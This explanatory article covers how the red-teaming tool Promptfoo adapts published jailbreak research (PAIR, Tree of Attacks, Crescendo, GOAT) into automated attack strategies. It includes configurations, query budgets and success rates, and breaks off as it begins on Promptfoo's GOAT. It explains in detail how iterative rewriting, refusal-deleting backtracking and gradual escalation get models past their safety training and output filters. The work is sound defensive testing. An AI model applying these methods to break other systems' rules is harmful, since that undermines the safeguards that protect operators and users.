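# How Promptfoo turned published jailbreak research into red-team strategies

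## What Promptfoo is and how its attack strategies work

Promptfoo is an open-source tool for testing applications that use large language models (LLMs), the systems that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers run it from the command line or call it as a library from their own code. It began as a way to evaluate prompts by checking that a model gives good answers to ordinary inputs, and red teaming was added later. *Red teaming*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, describes the practice as probing a system with adversarial test cases to find unsafe, insecure or rule-breaking behaviour before release.

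Many of those test cases are attempts at a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its developer or operator has forbidden. Researchers have published automated methods for finding jailbreaks, and Promptfoo has turned several of them into "strategies" that a developer can switch on with a line of configuration.

### From prompt tests to OpenAI

Ian Webster, who founded Promptfoo with Michael D'Angelo, previously led LLM engineering at the chat platform Discord. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he found the security tools available there ill suited to AI products. In *Celebrating 100,000 Users*, D'Angelo dates the first open-source release to 2023 and says the investment in red teaming came later. Exactly when red teaming began is unclear, but the feature existed by the summer of 2024, when Promptfoo published a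 red-team guide to jailbreaking the image generator DALL-E (1 July) and announced "new" red-teaming plugins (14 August). In its funding announcement that July, Promptfoo said it aimed to become the open-source standard for AI penetration tests and red-team evaluations.

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, and promised to keep developing the open-source project. The deal had not yet closed, but in a note dated 16 March 2026 on the project's front page, Promptfoo wrote that it "has joined OpenAI", so the deal seems to have closed in about a week.

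In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, committed more specifically to maintaining the open-source suite for any AI model or application and to supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". That matters because people use the tool to test models from OpenAI's competitors. When Promptfoo described itself as part of OpenAI that spring, the code still carried the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy the code, change it and continue developing it without OpenAI. They would not get access to Promptfoo's servers, though, which some of the strategies need to run.

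OpenAI has since come to rely on Promptfoo for its own customers. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its hosted evaluation product, and recommended Promptfoo as a replacement. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled existing evals to become read-only on 31 October and the product to shut down on 30 November. The day after the scheduled shutdown, Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, warned developers who had not moved that a release pipeline might still show tests as passing when they had never run. OpenAI also offers enterprises a managed product, OpenAI Red Teaming, and directs people who want an open-source option to Promptfoo.

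### Plugins and strategies

The target is the model or application being tested. An attacker model is a separate LLM that writes and revises the messages Promptfoo sends to the target, and a judge is an LLM that scores how far the target's reply meets the attack's goal. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that succeeded, based on the judge's scores. An ASR means little without the number of attempts, the set of prompts and the judge used to produce it.

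Promptfoo divides the attacker's work between plugins and strategies. A plugin generates test cases for one kind of failure. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists plugins for failures such as hate speech, leaks of personal data, database attacks, and endorsing a competitor's products. A strategy determines whether a test case reaches the target as the plugin wrote it, in encoded form, after repeated rewriting, or over the course of a conversation. A strategy applies to the output of every plugin in the scan unless the developer restricts it.

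This split makes it practical to borrow from research. A jailbreak paper usually tests its method on a fixed list of harmful requests. Promptfoo can take the method alone and apply it to whatever its plugins have written about the user's own application. However, the paper's success rate was measured on its own list and may not carry over to attacks on, for example, a shop's refund rule.

Most strategies in Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* catalogue, as of early 2026, fall into four groups. Static strategies apply a fixed rule to the text. They encode it in Base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary characters), swap letters for digits, turn it into Morse code, or paste it into a well-known jailbreak template. They need little compute because they don't use an attacker model. Promptfoo acknowledges that they are also easy to detect and that model developers have often patched against them.

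Dynamic single-turn strategies still deliver the attack in one message, but an attacker model develops that message, typically over many attempts. The simplest is `jailbreak`, a loop of rewriting and scoring closely related to the published attack PAIR. `jailbreak:tree` follows the Tree of Attacks paper by exploring several lines of rewriting as branches. `jailbreak:composite` chains techniques from several papers. `jailbreak:meta`, which Promptfoo's *Release Notes* date to October 2025, uses a memory of all its attempts to choose the next type of attack.

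Multi-turn strategies spread the attack over a conversation. Crescendo escalates in small steps, GOAT adapts an attack agent from Meta, and Hydra, added in November 2025, switches between branches of a conversation. Some of these strategies use backtracking, which means they remove a refused exchange from the conversation and try another message from that point. Promptfoo reserves multi-turn strategies for conversational applications. Many of these applications are stateful targets, which keep the history themselves, so the tester sends only the newest message.

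The regression group contains only `retry`, which adds test cases that the target previously failed back into the suite. Outside the four groups, developers can write their own strategies or layer existing ones.

The strategies get much more expensive to run further down this list. A static strategy sends the target one request per test case. A dynamic strategy calls both the attacker model and the target repeatedly, and by default it stops only when it gets a harmful output or uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that providers count to meter usage.

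### A refund test from start to finish

Suppose a shop runs a support chatbot that can look up orders and explain the returns policy, but only staff can approve refunds. The developer wants to know whether a persistent customer could talk the chatbot into granting a refund anyway.

The command `promptfoo redteam init` creates a configuration file. In it the developer enters the target and a purpose, a short description of what the chatbot is for, which Promptfoo uses to make the test cases fit the application. A ready-made plugin called `contracts` comes close to the refund rule, since it tests whether an application enters into commitments without supervision. For the rule itself there is the `policy` plugin, which writes test cases against any rule the developer states in plain language. The part of the file that sets the strategy and its limits can be very short:

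```yaml
redteam:
  numTests: 5
  maxCharsPerMessage: 280
  strategies:
    - id: jailbreak
      config:
        plugins:
          - policy
```

`numTests` sets how many test cases each plugin generates; the value here, five, is also the default. `maxCharsPerMessage` limits the length of each message, which is useful if the shop's chat window has a limit too. Promptfoo discards rewritten messages longer than `maxCharsPerMessage`. The last lines apply the strategy only to the refund rule, so that none of the budget goes to using it on other plugins.

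The next command, `promptfoo redteam run`, generates the test cases and carries out the attacks. The `policy` plugin writes five messages in which an invented customer asks for a refund that the chatbot has no authority to give. In one, for example, the return period ended a month ago. The chatbot declines and offers to pass the matter to a colleague. The judge gives that reply a low score, and the attacker model receives the reply and the score and rephrases the request. This repeats until either the judge finds that the chatbot has granted the refund or the budget runs out.

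A judge, which Promptfoo calls a "grader", then decides whether the test case passes or fails. This final verdict is separate from the scoring inside the loop. A pass means that the chatbot kept to the rule, so a successful attack shows up in the results as a failed test.

The grader may need help with borderline replies, such as a chatbot's statement that it has "submitted" a refund for approval, which may or may not break the rule. The developer can settle such cases in advance with written guidance, which overrides the default criteria where the two conflict, or with sample replies that each carry a verdict, a score and a reason. Promptfoo's examples for the `contracts` plugin are a plain refusal, which passes, and the reply "I've booked your flight", which fails. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* describes a hosted set-up in which the grader receives the prompt, the reply and the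 grading criteria. A chatbot that announces a refund it cannot pay would therefore probably still fail the test, and the shop would have to check its payment records to learn whether any money moved.

The `basic` strategy, which sends the plugin's five messages unaltered, is worth running alongside `jailbreak` for comparison. If the chatbot grants a refund in response to one of those messages, no jailbreak was necessary, and a high failure rate under `jailbreak` would overstate the attack's effectiveness. `promptfoo redteam report` displays the results, and once the developer has fixed the chatbot, `retry` can rerun the failed cases in later scans.

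### Why text in and text out is enough

The refund test used a black-box method, because the attacker model only sent text to the chatbot and read its replies. White-box methods use the model's internals. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to calculate how changing individual tokens in a prompt would shift the model's output. Promptfoo's catalogue includes GCG, but Promptfoo generates those prompts on its own servers, where it has no access to the target's weights. It therefore has to run the search on another model and hope that the resulting prompt also works on the target.

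The shop's developer most likely uses a model through a provider's API and can't inspect its weights. The developer also needs to test more than the model. The refund rule may be in the shop's instructions to the model, in a filter on outgoing messages, in the refund system's permissions, or in all of these, and a black-box test checks them together, as a customer would encounter them. PAIR, Tree of Attacks, Crescendo and GOAT all work through text alone, so Promptfoo could adapt them to any application that accepts a message and returns one.

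A black-box failure doesn't reveal where the fault lies. Webster expects this to become a bigger problem as applications turn into agents with sub-agents. He told Insight Partners, an investor in the company, that "it's going to be hard to take that black-box approach". He wants developers to instrument their applications so that the red-teaming software can learn from internal records. Promptfoo took a step in that direction in November 2025, when it gave strategies access to traces, the logs of an application's intermediate steps.

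### What leaves the user's machine

Promptfoo advertises that its evaluations run "100% locally", but testers with confidential material should know before their first scan that red teaming may not. A red-team run generates attacks, queries the target and grades the replies. Only the querying always happens from the user's machine, which sends requests directly to the provider hosting the target.

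By default, Promptfoo handles the other two on its own servers if the user has neither an OpenAI API key nor a usable login to ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). Remote generation sends Promptfoo the application's stated purpose, the plugin settings and the user's email address. Remote grading also sends the prompts, the target's replies and the grading criteria. API keys in local environment variables are not sent, but Promptfoo warns against typing real secrets into its set-up and test forms, because the contents of those forms are sent.

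With an OpenAI key, generation and grading go through the user's own OpenAI account, and Promptfoo usually receives only telemetry, such as which commands and plugin types the user ran. But much of the catalogue is remote-only, including two of the three default strategies, `jailbreak:meta` and `jailbreak:composite`, as well as GOAT, Hydra and the newer `jailbreak:goblin`. Many plugins are remote-only too, including those for bias, medicine and finance and a group that Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* calls "Unaligned Harmful Content Plugins". Judging by the name, one reason may be that a commercial model with ordinary safety training would often refuse to write such prompts. The refund test is unaffected because it uses `policy` and `jailbreak`, which aren't remote-only.

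Setting `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REMOTE_GENERATION=true` disables remote generation and the plugins and strategies that depend on it. Promptfoo states that this does not isolate the machine from the network. Telemetry has a separate switch, and licence checks and any sharing of results continue. The open-source version's usage limits also still apply when using a local model, because they are based on the number of probes, or requests to the target, regardless of who supplies the inference. Ten attempts at each of the five refund cases would therefore use fifty probes.

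Promptfoo's documentation is inconsistent about the `provider` field. According to *Red team Configuration*, it selects the model that generates adversarial inputs, but according to *Configuring Inference*, it controls grading and has no effect on generation. A tester who relies on this field to keep attack text in-house would be wise to monitor network traffic during a trial run.

Under its *Privacy Notice*, last updated on 13 March 2026, Promptfoo may disclose personal information to affiliates in its corporate group, which now includes OpenAI. The notice does not cover data that Promptfoo processes for business customers. For organisations that cannot send any data out, Promptfoo sells an on-premises enterprise version that runs every plugin inside the customer's network.

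## Refining one prompt: PAIR, Tree of Attacks and Promptfoo's versions

In October 2023, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a rewriting loop much like the one in the refund test. That December, a group from Yale, Google Research and the security company Robust Intelligence extended it into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). Promptfoo has a strategy similar to each, with its own changes.

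### PAIR: many short attempts

The white-box attack GCG needs hundreds of thousands of queries, and its prompts look like gibberish. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, wanted readable prompts of the sort people write by hand, without needing people to write them. Their loop has four steps:

1. The attacker model receives the goal and writes a candidate prompt, along with a short note on how it improves on the last one.
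2. The target answers the prompt.
3. The judge decides whether the prompt and reply amount to a jailbreak.
4. If they don't, the prompt, the reply and the verdict go into the attacker model's history, and it tries again.

PAIR's attacker model keeps a history of earlier attempts and can use each refusal to improve the next prompt, while the target receives every prompt in a new conversation. PAIR can therefore send dozens of prompts and still be a single-turn attack, because the prompt that succeeds works without the earlier ones in the target's context.

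Chao and colleagues call one run of the loop a stream. For each harmful request they ran 30 streams of at most three iterations each, for a maximum of 90 queries. They chose this wide, shallow search after trying longer streams against Vicuna, an open model. Most jailbreaks came on the first or second query, and further iterations added less and less. Past 50 iterations the results got worse because the attacker model started repeating itself. But Vicuna was easy to jailbreak, which helps explain the early successes. Longer streams might be more useful against a resistant target.

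The choice of attacker model also mattered. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with the open model Mixtral as the attacker, but only 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and because it was harder to keep to the required output format. Promptfoo users who generate attacks with a commercial model could have the same trouble with harmful-content tests, though probably not with tests that request a refund.

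With Mixtral as the attacker, PAIR jailbroke Gemini Pro on 73 of 100 requests, GPT-3.5 on 51 and GPT-4 on 48. It succeeded on only 4 requests against Llama 2, 3 against Claude Instant 1.2 and none against Claude 2.1. The paper's query counts cover only successful attacks, which took an average of 10 queries against Vicuna and 23.7 against GPT-4. An unsuccessful attack could use all 90 queries allowed.

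These numbers also depend on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the humans most often, at 88%, but it flagged 16% of the non-jailbreaks as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier, which wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. That trade-off makes sense for a loop that stops at the first success, because every extra query is another chance for a false alarm to end the attack.

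### TAP: branches and pruning

A PAIR stream follows one line of rewriting, so if that line can't lead to a jailbreak, the stream's remaining attempts will fail too. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) had the attacker model write several variations at each step and continue from the most promising.

In Tree of Attacks, each round starts with the attacker model writing four variations of every prompt still in play. A second model, the evaluator, discards variations that no longer match the attack's goal. The rest go to the target, and the evaluator, acting as judge, scores the replies from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the attack. Otherwise the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, for up to ten rounds.

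The off-topic check saves queries. In the refund test, a rewritten message might end up as a question about how long refunds usually take. The chatbot would break no rule by answering it, so the attacker would have wasted a query.

The first round has four candidates and the second has up to 16. From the third round on, ten surviving prompts with four variations each make at most 40 candidates per round. Ten full rounds would produce 4 + 16 + (8 × 40) = 340 candidates, but far fewer seem to reach the target in practice. Against Llama 2, TAP averaged only 66.4 queries per request, even though it failed on 96% of requests.

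Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP and PAIR on the same 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their average query counts include failed attacks, unlike those in the PAIR paper.

| Target | TAP success | TAP queries | PAIR success | PAIR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
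| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on the three OpenAI models, with fewer queries. The comparison on Claude 3 Opus is less even. PAIR was apparently limited to 60 queries, since it averaged exactly 60 on Llama 2, where it failed on every request, and it averaged close to 60 on Claude. TAP could use more, so some of its lead on Claude may reflect a larger query budget. PAIR's 60% success rate on GPT-4 also differs from the 48% in its own paper, which used a different version of GPT-4, different requests, and a different attacker model and judge.

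To find out which additions helped, Mehrotra and colleagues removed them one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though this version got 40 tries at each request and needed only one to succeed. Without the off-topic check, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. They attribute this drop in success to off-topic prompts, which can crowd out more promising ones because only ten prompts survive each round.

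TAP also worked when Llama Guard replaced the target's unsafe replies with refusals, which matters for anyone testing a whole application. It still succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4 and 96% of those to GPT-4o, though GPT-4o now took 50 queries on average.

Newer models have since replaced all of these targets, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but automated single-turn attacks have continued to work. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, D'Angelo reported that Promptfoo's single-turn strategies raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 61.0% that same day.

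### What `jailbreak` does differently

Promptfoo's `jailbreak` runs a single stream. According to Promptfoo's *Iterative Jailbreaks Strategy*, it makes four iterations by default, which the developer can change with `numIterations`. PAIR has a similar depth of three iterations per stream, but it runs 30 streams. A target that passes at Promptfoo's default setting has therefore withstood four attempts, where PAIR could have made 90.

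The sample configuration on the same page raises the limit to 50. The PAIR experiments suggest that one very long stream is a poor use of 50 queries. A tester who can make more calls could raise `numTests` instead, so that the plugin supplies more starting points. Unlike PAIR's fresh starts on the same test case, these would be different test cases, but they would still add breadth.

Keeping the target free of memory takes some care with real applications. A stateful support chatbot would keep the refund requests it had just refused in its history, so the attack would turn into a conversation. Promptfoo can start a new session for every iteration, but the developer has to configure the session ID to use `context.uuid`, which changes each time.

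In PAIR, one judge both guides the rewriting and ends the loop. In Promptfoo, the plugin's grader can also end the loop. If the grader finds a violation, the loop stops before the judge rates that reply, so a later judge error can't hide a real violation. If the first reply breaks the rule, the judge never rates anything, and the failed test can show a `highestScore` of 0. Promptfoo advises users to rely on the grader's verdict.

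### The missing credit to PAIR

Promptfoo traces `jailbreak` to "techniques like the Tree of Attacks method" on a page that doesn't mention PAIR. Promptfoo's strategy catalogue lists no paper for `jailbreak`. Neither does *strategies.ts*, a copy of the catalogue's underlying data from about August 2025 on the code-hosting site DagsHub.

Promptfoo's documentation credits TAP for `jailbreak`, but the strategy it describes has no branches or pruning. Mehrotra and colleagues describe PAIR as TAP without those two features, so by their description `jailbreak` is a version of PAIR. The credit to TAP may be an innocent mistake, since TAP contains PAIR's loop and a developer working from the TAP paper could have arrived at `jailbreak` by leaving out the tree.

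Promptfoo's vulnerability database has an entry called *Automated LLM Jailbreak*, which links to the PAIR paper and recommends regular red teaming with "techniques like PAIR". The entry doesn't mention that Promptfoo has such a technique. It also lists Mixtral among the affected systems, although Chao and colleagues only used Mixtral to carry out the attacks. An earlier version of the entry is dated 1 October 2023, but Promptfoo can't have written it then, because the paper was first submitted eleven days later.

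Adding a "Based on" column to the documentation would fix this. *Attack strategies*, the equivalent page for the Strands Agents toolkit, has one for its five built-in strategies.

### `jailbreak:tree` in the documentation and in the code

Promptfoo credits the paper by Mehrotra and colleagues on its `jailbreak:tree` page, *Tree-based Jailbreaks Strategy*. The page describes branches and sub-branches but doesn't mention scoring, pruning or an off-topic check, and it offers no settings for the size of the tree. Microsoft's documentation for its own version of TAP includes the paper's width, depth and branching factor, and describes the pruning of low-scoring and off-topic branches.

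Promptfoo's code has more to it than the page suggests. DagsHub's *iterativeTree.test.ts*, also from a copy of about August 2025, contains the automated checks that Promptfoo's developers run on this strategy. The code may have changed since, but at that point the number of branches depended on how well a prompt had scored and how deep in the tree it was:

| Score | At the root | Depth 2 | Depth 4 |
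|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In these values, the number of branches rises with the score and falls by one for every two levels of depth, staying between one and five. TAP always makes four. Promptfoo's version therefore tries more variations of prompts that score well early and narrows as the search goes deeper.

Promptfoo also adds a three-point penalty when certain phrases appear, so a rating of 8 becomes 5. The attacker model receives a note about the penalty along with the score. Mehrotra and colleagues describe no such penalty.

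The off-topic check comes from TAP, but Promptfoo may use it differently. TAP deletes an off-topic prompt before the target receives it. In the DagsHub copy, the message returned to the attacker model can combine a reply from the target, a score and a note that the prompt was off-topic. This suggests that off-topic prompts could still reach the target. If so, Promptfoo kept the check but lost at least some of its benefit in TAP, which was to reduce queries to the target.

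Promptfoo also tries to keep the surviving prompts different from one another, whereas TAP selects them only by score. It measures similarity by dividing the number of words two prompts share by the number of distinct words in both. For example, "hello world" and "hello there" share one word out of three, so they score 0.33. The measure takes little compute but is crude, since two prompts that make the same argument in different words can count as dissimilar.

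It's also hard to tell how much this selection matters. In the DagsHub copy, the main check has the function choose three of four prompts, which have scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5. The "very different" prompt it should pick has a score of 6, so choosing the three highest scores would give the same answer. The other two checks would also pass if the function ignored diversity.

The documentation and the code also disagree about how sub-branches grow. Promptfoo writes that they grow from "hypothetical responses", but the code has one function that fetches the target's actual reply and another that adds a reply to the attacker model's history. The page is probably just loosely worded. The strategy's cost is also unclear, because its own page rates it "medium" and the catalogue rates it "high". `jailbreak` has the same mismatch.

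### The cost of 50 tests

A scan with ten plugins and the default five test cases each has 50 tests. With `jailbreak` at its default of four iterations, the scan sends the target at most 50 × 4 = 200 requests. The attacker model, the judge and the grader add their own calls, so if each runs once per iteration, the scan could make up to 800 calls in total. The real total will usually be lower because the loop stops when an attack succeeds.

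The same sum for the other settings shows how much smaller Promptfoo's default search is than the ones in the papers:

| Method and setting | Most target calls per test | For 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| `jailbreak`, default | 4 | 200 |
| `jailbreak:meta`, default | 10 | 500 |
| `jailbreak`, 50 iterations | 50 | 2,500 |
| PAIR, 30 streams of 3 | 90 | 4,500 |
| TAP, if no prompt is off-topic | 340 | 17,000 |

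A small budget is reasonable for a scan that developers repeat after every change, but passing such a scan is weak evidence that the application resists PAIR or TAP. For `jailbreak:tree`, Promptfoo gives no maximum and recommends trying it on a few tests and plugins first.

### The Meta-agent: one stream with a memory

The catalogue marks `jailbreak`, but not `jailbreak:tree`, as recommended. The newer recommendation is `jailbreak:meta`, the Meta-agent strategy (unrelated to the company Meta). According to Promptfoo's *Meta-Agent Jailbreaks Strategy*, it builds its own list of attack types for the target. When one type fails, it switches to a fundamentally different one, whereas `jailbreak` keeps refining the same idea.

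This is another way to address the problem that Chao and colleagues had with long streams. PAIR gets variety by starting over 30 times, and no stream uses results from the others. The Meta-agent makes up to ten attempts by default and keeps the earlier ones in memory, so it should repeat fewer failed approaches. Promptfoo cites no paper for the method. It recommends the Meta-agent for production systems with stronger defences. It recommends plain `jailbreak` for large scans where cost matters, or for users without access to Promptfoo's cloud service, which stores the Meta-agent's memory.

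Both strategies read their limit from the same environment variable, `PROMPTFOO_NUM_JAILBREAK_ITERATIONS`. A developer who sets it to 4 to limit the cost of `jailbreak` may unintentionally cut the Meta-agent from ten attempts to four. Setting `numIterations` separately for each strategy is safer.

The Meta-agent can also stop early if it "determines the target is secure". With the default settings, a language model makes this judgment after fewer than ten attempts, so a tester should record the result as an attack that found no vulnerability.

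## Attacks spread over a conversation: Crescendo, GOAT and Hydra

PAIR, Tree of Attacks and the Meta-agent have to fit a whole attack into one message. A customer seeking an undeserved refund would more likely chat for a while, ask how exceptions work, and build on any concessions in the chatbot's replies. Microsoft researchers published an automated attack of this kind, Crescendo, in April 2024, and Meta's GOAT followed that October. Promptfoo has adapted both and since added Hydra and Goblin, two multi-turn strategies of its own.

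### Crescendo: small steps and deleted refusals

A Crescendo conversation starts with a harmless question about the general topic. Each later message asks for a little more and refers back to what the target has just written, so the attacker rarely has to name the forbidden content. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. They think Crescendo works on LLMs because the models tend to follow patterns and to weight recent text heavily, especially text they produced themselves.

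They tested the idea on Llama 2 70B with a mild three-message example meant to produce a paragraph containing a swear word. With all three messages in order, the probability of compliance was 99.9%. Without the first message, it fell to 17.3%. It fell below 1% when the last message named the word instead of referring back to the target's text. This is one example on one model, and the figures only measure how likely the reply was to begin with a word of agreement. But they help explain why a filter that checks each user message separately could miss Crescendo, since the explicitly worded version failed.

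Russinovich and colleagues automated the attack in a tool called Crescendomation, with GPT-4 as both attacker model and judge. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model summarises the target's last reply and writes the next message.
2. The target answers, with the conversation so far as context.
3. A judge checks for a refusal or a triggered content filter. If it finds one, the tool backtracks by deleting the message from the target's history, while the attacker model keeps its own record of the refusal.
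4. If the target did answer, a judge scores how far the reply accomplishes the task, and the attacker model receives the score.

Another judge reviews the reasoning behind each score, because GPT-4 sometimes agreed that a reply fulfilled the task but still marked it as a failure for breaking safety rules.

Russinovich and colleagues tested how much backtracking contributed by running 15 tasks against GPT-4 with zero, five and ten backtracks allowed. Some tasks succeeded every time without backtracking. Others often failed without it, and doubling the number of rounds made up only part of the difference.

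The standard limits were ten rounds and ten backtracks per conversation, and ten conversations per task. In the published pseudocode, a refused message uses a round, so a ten-round conversation could not have more than ten backtracks. But the experiments include runs with ten rounds and 20 backtracks, which suggests that the real tool counts the two separately. If so, the standard limits would allow up to 20 requests to the target per conversation and 200 per task.

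On 50 harmful requests, Crescendomation succeeded in 56.2% of its conversations with GPT-4 and 82.6% of those with Gemini Pro. PAIR, judged the same way, succeeded in 40.0% and 33.0%. Crescendomation succeeded at least once in ten tries for 98% of the requests on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro, compared with 76% and 80% for PAIR. Russinovich and colleagues report in their abstract that Crescendomation improved on other methods by 29–61% on GPT-4, which appears to be the gap divided by Crescendo's own success rate. The gap itself was 16 to 34 percentage points.

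The tool was still less effective than a person using the same technique. It succeeded at least once on 91 of 100 further requests, and the researchers then succeeded on the remaining nine by hand.

### Promptfoo's `crescendo` and Microsoft's PyRIT

Microsoft released Crescendomation as part of PyRIT, its open-source red-teaming toolkit. PyRIT's Crescendo attack defaults to the paper's limits of ten turns and ten backtracks.

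Other researchers have used it at those settings. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes 20 PyRIT conversations for each combination of model and goal. One target had circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers held a range of single-turn attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%, but PyRIT's judge scored 54.2% of the Crescendo attacks as successful. The true figure may differ, because the judge didn't always apply the researchers' definition of success. They carried out five of the attacks by hand to be sure of them.

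Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy* page credits Microsoft's research for the `crescendo` strategy. It is unclear when Promptfoo first released the strategy, but it was already modifying it in version 0.117.5, around August 2025. The sample configuration allows five turns and five backtracks. The page doesn't say whether those are also the defaults, so anyone comparing results with PyRIT should set both to ten.

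At the sample settings, Promptfoo sends the target at most ten requests per conversation if it counts refusals separately from turns. The paper's figures of 98% and 100% come from ten conversations per task, each up to twice as long. Passing `crescendo` is therefore weak evidence, like passing `jailbreak`.

### When the target keeps the history

Crescendomation needs API access to the target, and the tester usually sends the whole conversation with every request. The tester can therefore easily delete a refusal by leaving it out of the next request. This was harder when Russinovich and colleagues attacked public chat services by hand. ChatGPT and Gemini let them edit a refused message and resubmit it, but on services without an edit function they had to start a new chat.

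Most deployed chatbots are closer to the harder case. If the shop's support chatbot is stateful, the tester can't remove a refusal from its record of the conversation.

Promptfoo handles the difference with a setting called `stateful`. By default it is `false`, and Promptfoo sends the full transcript at every turn. Each request is therefore longer than the last, so ten turns cost more than ten separate messages. With `stateful: true`, Promptfoo sends only the newest message, and the developer has to configure one session for all the turns so that the application recognises them as the same conversation. The `jailbreak` strategy should instead have a new session for every attempt.

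Getting the setting wrong could easily produce a meaningless pass. If the shop's chatbot stores the history and Promptfoo replays it anyway, the chatbot would receive every earlier exchange again at each turn, and would still have the refusals that Promptfoo had deleted from its own copy. If the chatbot stores nothing and Promptfoo doesn't replay the history, a late message such as "then do that for my order" would arrive without the context needed to interpret it, and the grader would record a pass. It's worth reading one full transcript before trusting a scan.

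Backtracking doesn't work on a stateful target, even with the right setting. Promptfoo automatically sets the number of backtracks to zero for Hydra and Goblin when `stateful` is `true`. It documents no such rule for `crescendo`, so testers should check what happens after a refusal with that strategy.

The loss is only partly a defect of the test. A real customer can't delete the chatbot's refusals either, so the stateful result is more realistic for the shop. But a customer could open a new chat and repeat only the messages that had worked, much as the Microsoft researchers did. Replay mode comes closer to testing this, if the application has an interface that accepts a full transcript.

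### Clarifying questions and early success

If the shop's chatbot asks for an order number before discussing a refund, an attacker model that keeps escalating without answering may waste its five turns. Promptfoo's "unblocking" feature detects such questions and supplies plausible answers. Each check takes at least one extra model call. The feature has been optional since version 0.117.8, from about August 2025, and is now off unless the developer sets `PROMPTFOO_ENABLE_UNBLOCKING=true`.

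Promptfoo recommends running without it first and enabling it if the target often asks for details. In the refund test, an invented order number may not be enough, because the chatbot would look it up and find nothing. The developer would probably have to create a test order and put its number in the test's stated purpose or in the rule given to the `policy` plugin.

By default, `crescendo` and `goat` stop at the first successful attack. With `continueAfterSuccess: true`, they continue to the turn limit and record every success, which can show how much further a chatbot will go once it has broken a rule. The verdict is still based on the first reply the grader flagged, so a chatbot that grants a refund on turn three and withdraws it on turn four fails.

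### GOAT: a choice of techniques at every turn

Crescendo relies only on escalation. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) wanted to imitate more closely how people attack chatbots, switching between tricks as the conversation develops. The attacker model in GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) starts with a goal and descriptions of seven known jailbreak techniques, which it can use separately or together. Adding another technique takes only a plain-language description, with no retraining.

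Before each message, the attacker model writes notes on the target's last reply, what that reply means for the goal, and which technique to use next. The target sees only the message, while the attacker model keeps all of its earlier reasoning.

In GOAT, the attacker model assesses its own progress during the conversation, and a judge scores the replies only afterwards. By the Meta researchers' count, this takes a third as many LLM calls per turn as Crescendo. GOAT also doesn't backtrack. A refusal stays in the target's history and the attacker model has to overcome it, so the published method should work on a stateful target without modification.

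Pavlova and colleagues used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and limited each conversation to five turns. They also built their own version of Crescendo, which used the same attacker model and sent the target at most five requests. An attack counted as successful if the judge, Llama 3 70B, found any reply in the conversation unsafe. The ten-attempt columns show the share of requests for which at least one of ten conversations succeeded.

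| Target | GOAT, one attempt | GOAT, ten attempts | Crescendo, one attempt | Crescendo, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.4% | 91.6% | 40.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70.9% | 87.9% | 31.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.0% | 85.3% | 22.6% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.6% | 91.2% | 24.2% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 96.5% | 37.7% | 59.6% |

GOAT did better than Crescendo against every target, and one GOAT attempt succeeded more often than ten Crescendo attempts. But the five-request limit suits GOAT. Crescendo spends its first turns on harmless questions, and Pavlova and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more turns to be most effective. In Microsoft's own tests, which allowed ten rounds and backtracking, Crescendo succeeded at least once on 98% of requests to GPT-4. Those tests used different requests, a different judge and a different version of GPT-4, so it's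 hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the limit.

Meta's attacker model was also unusual because it was trained to be helpful whether or not a request was safe. Pavlova and colleagues write that GOAT's success depends heavily on this choice of model.

Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2025) added larger target models in the version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July. With ten attempts, GOAT reached a success rate of 91% against Llama 3.1 70B and 94% against GPT-4o.

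### What testers can see of Promptfoo's GOAT

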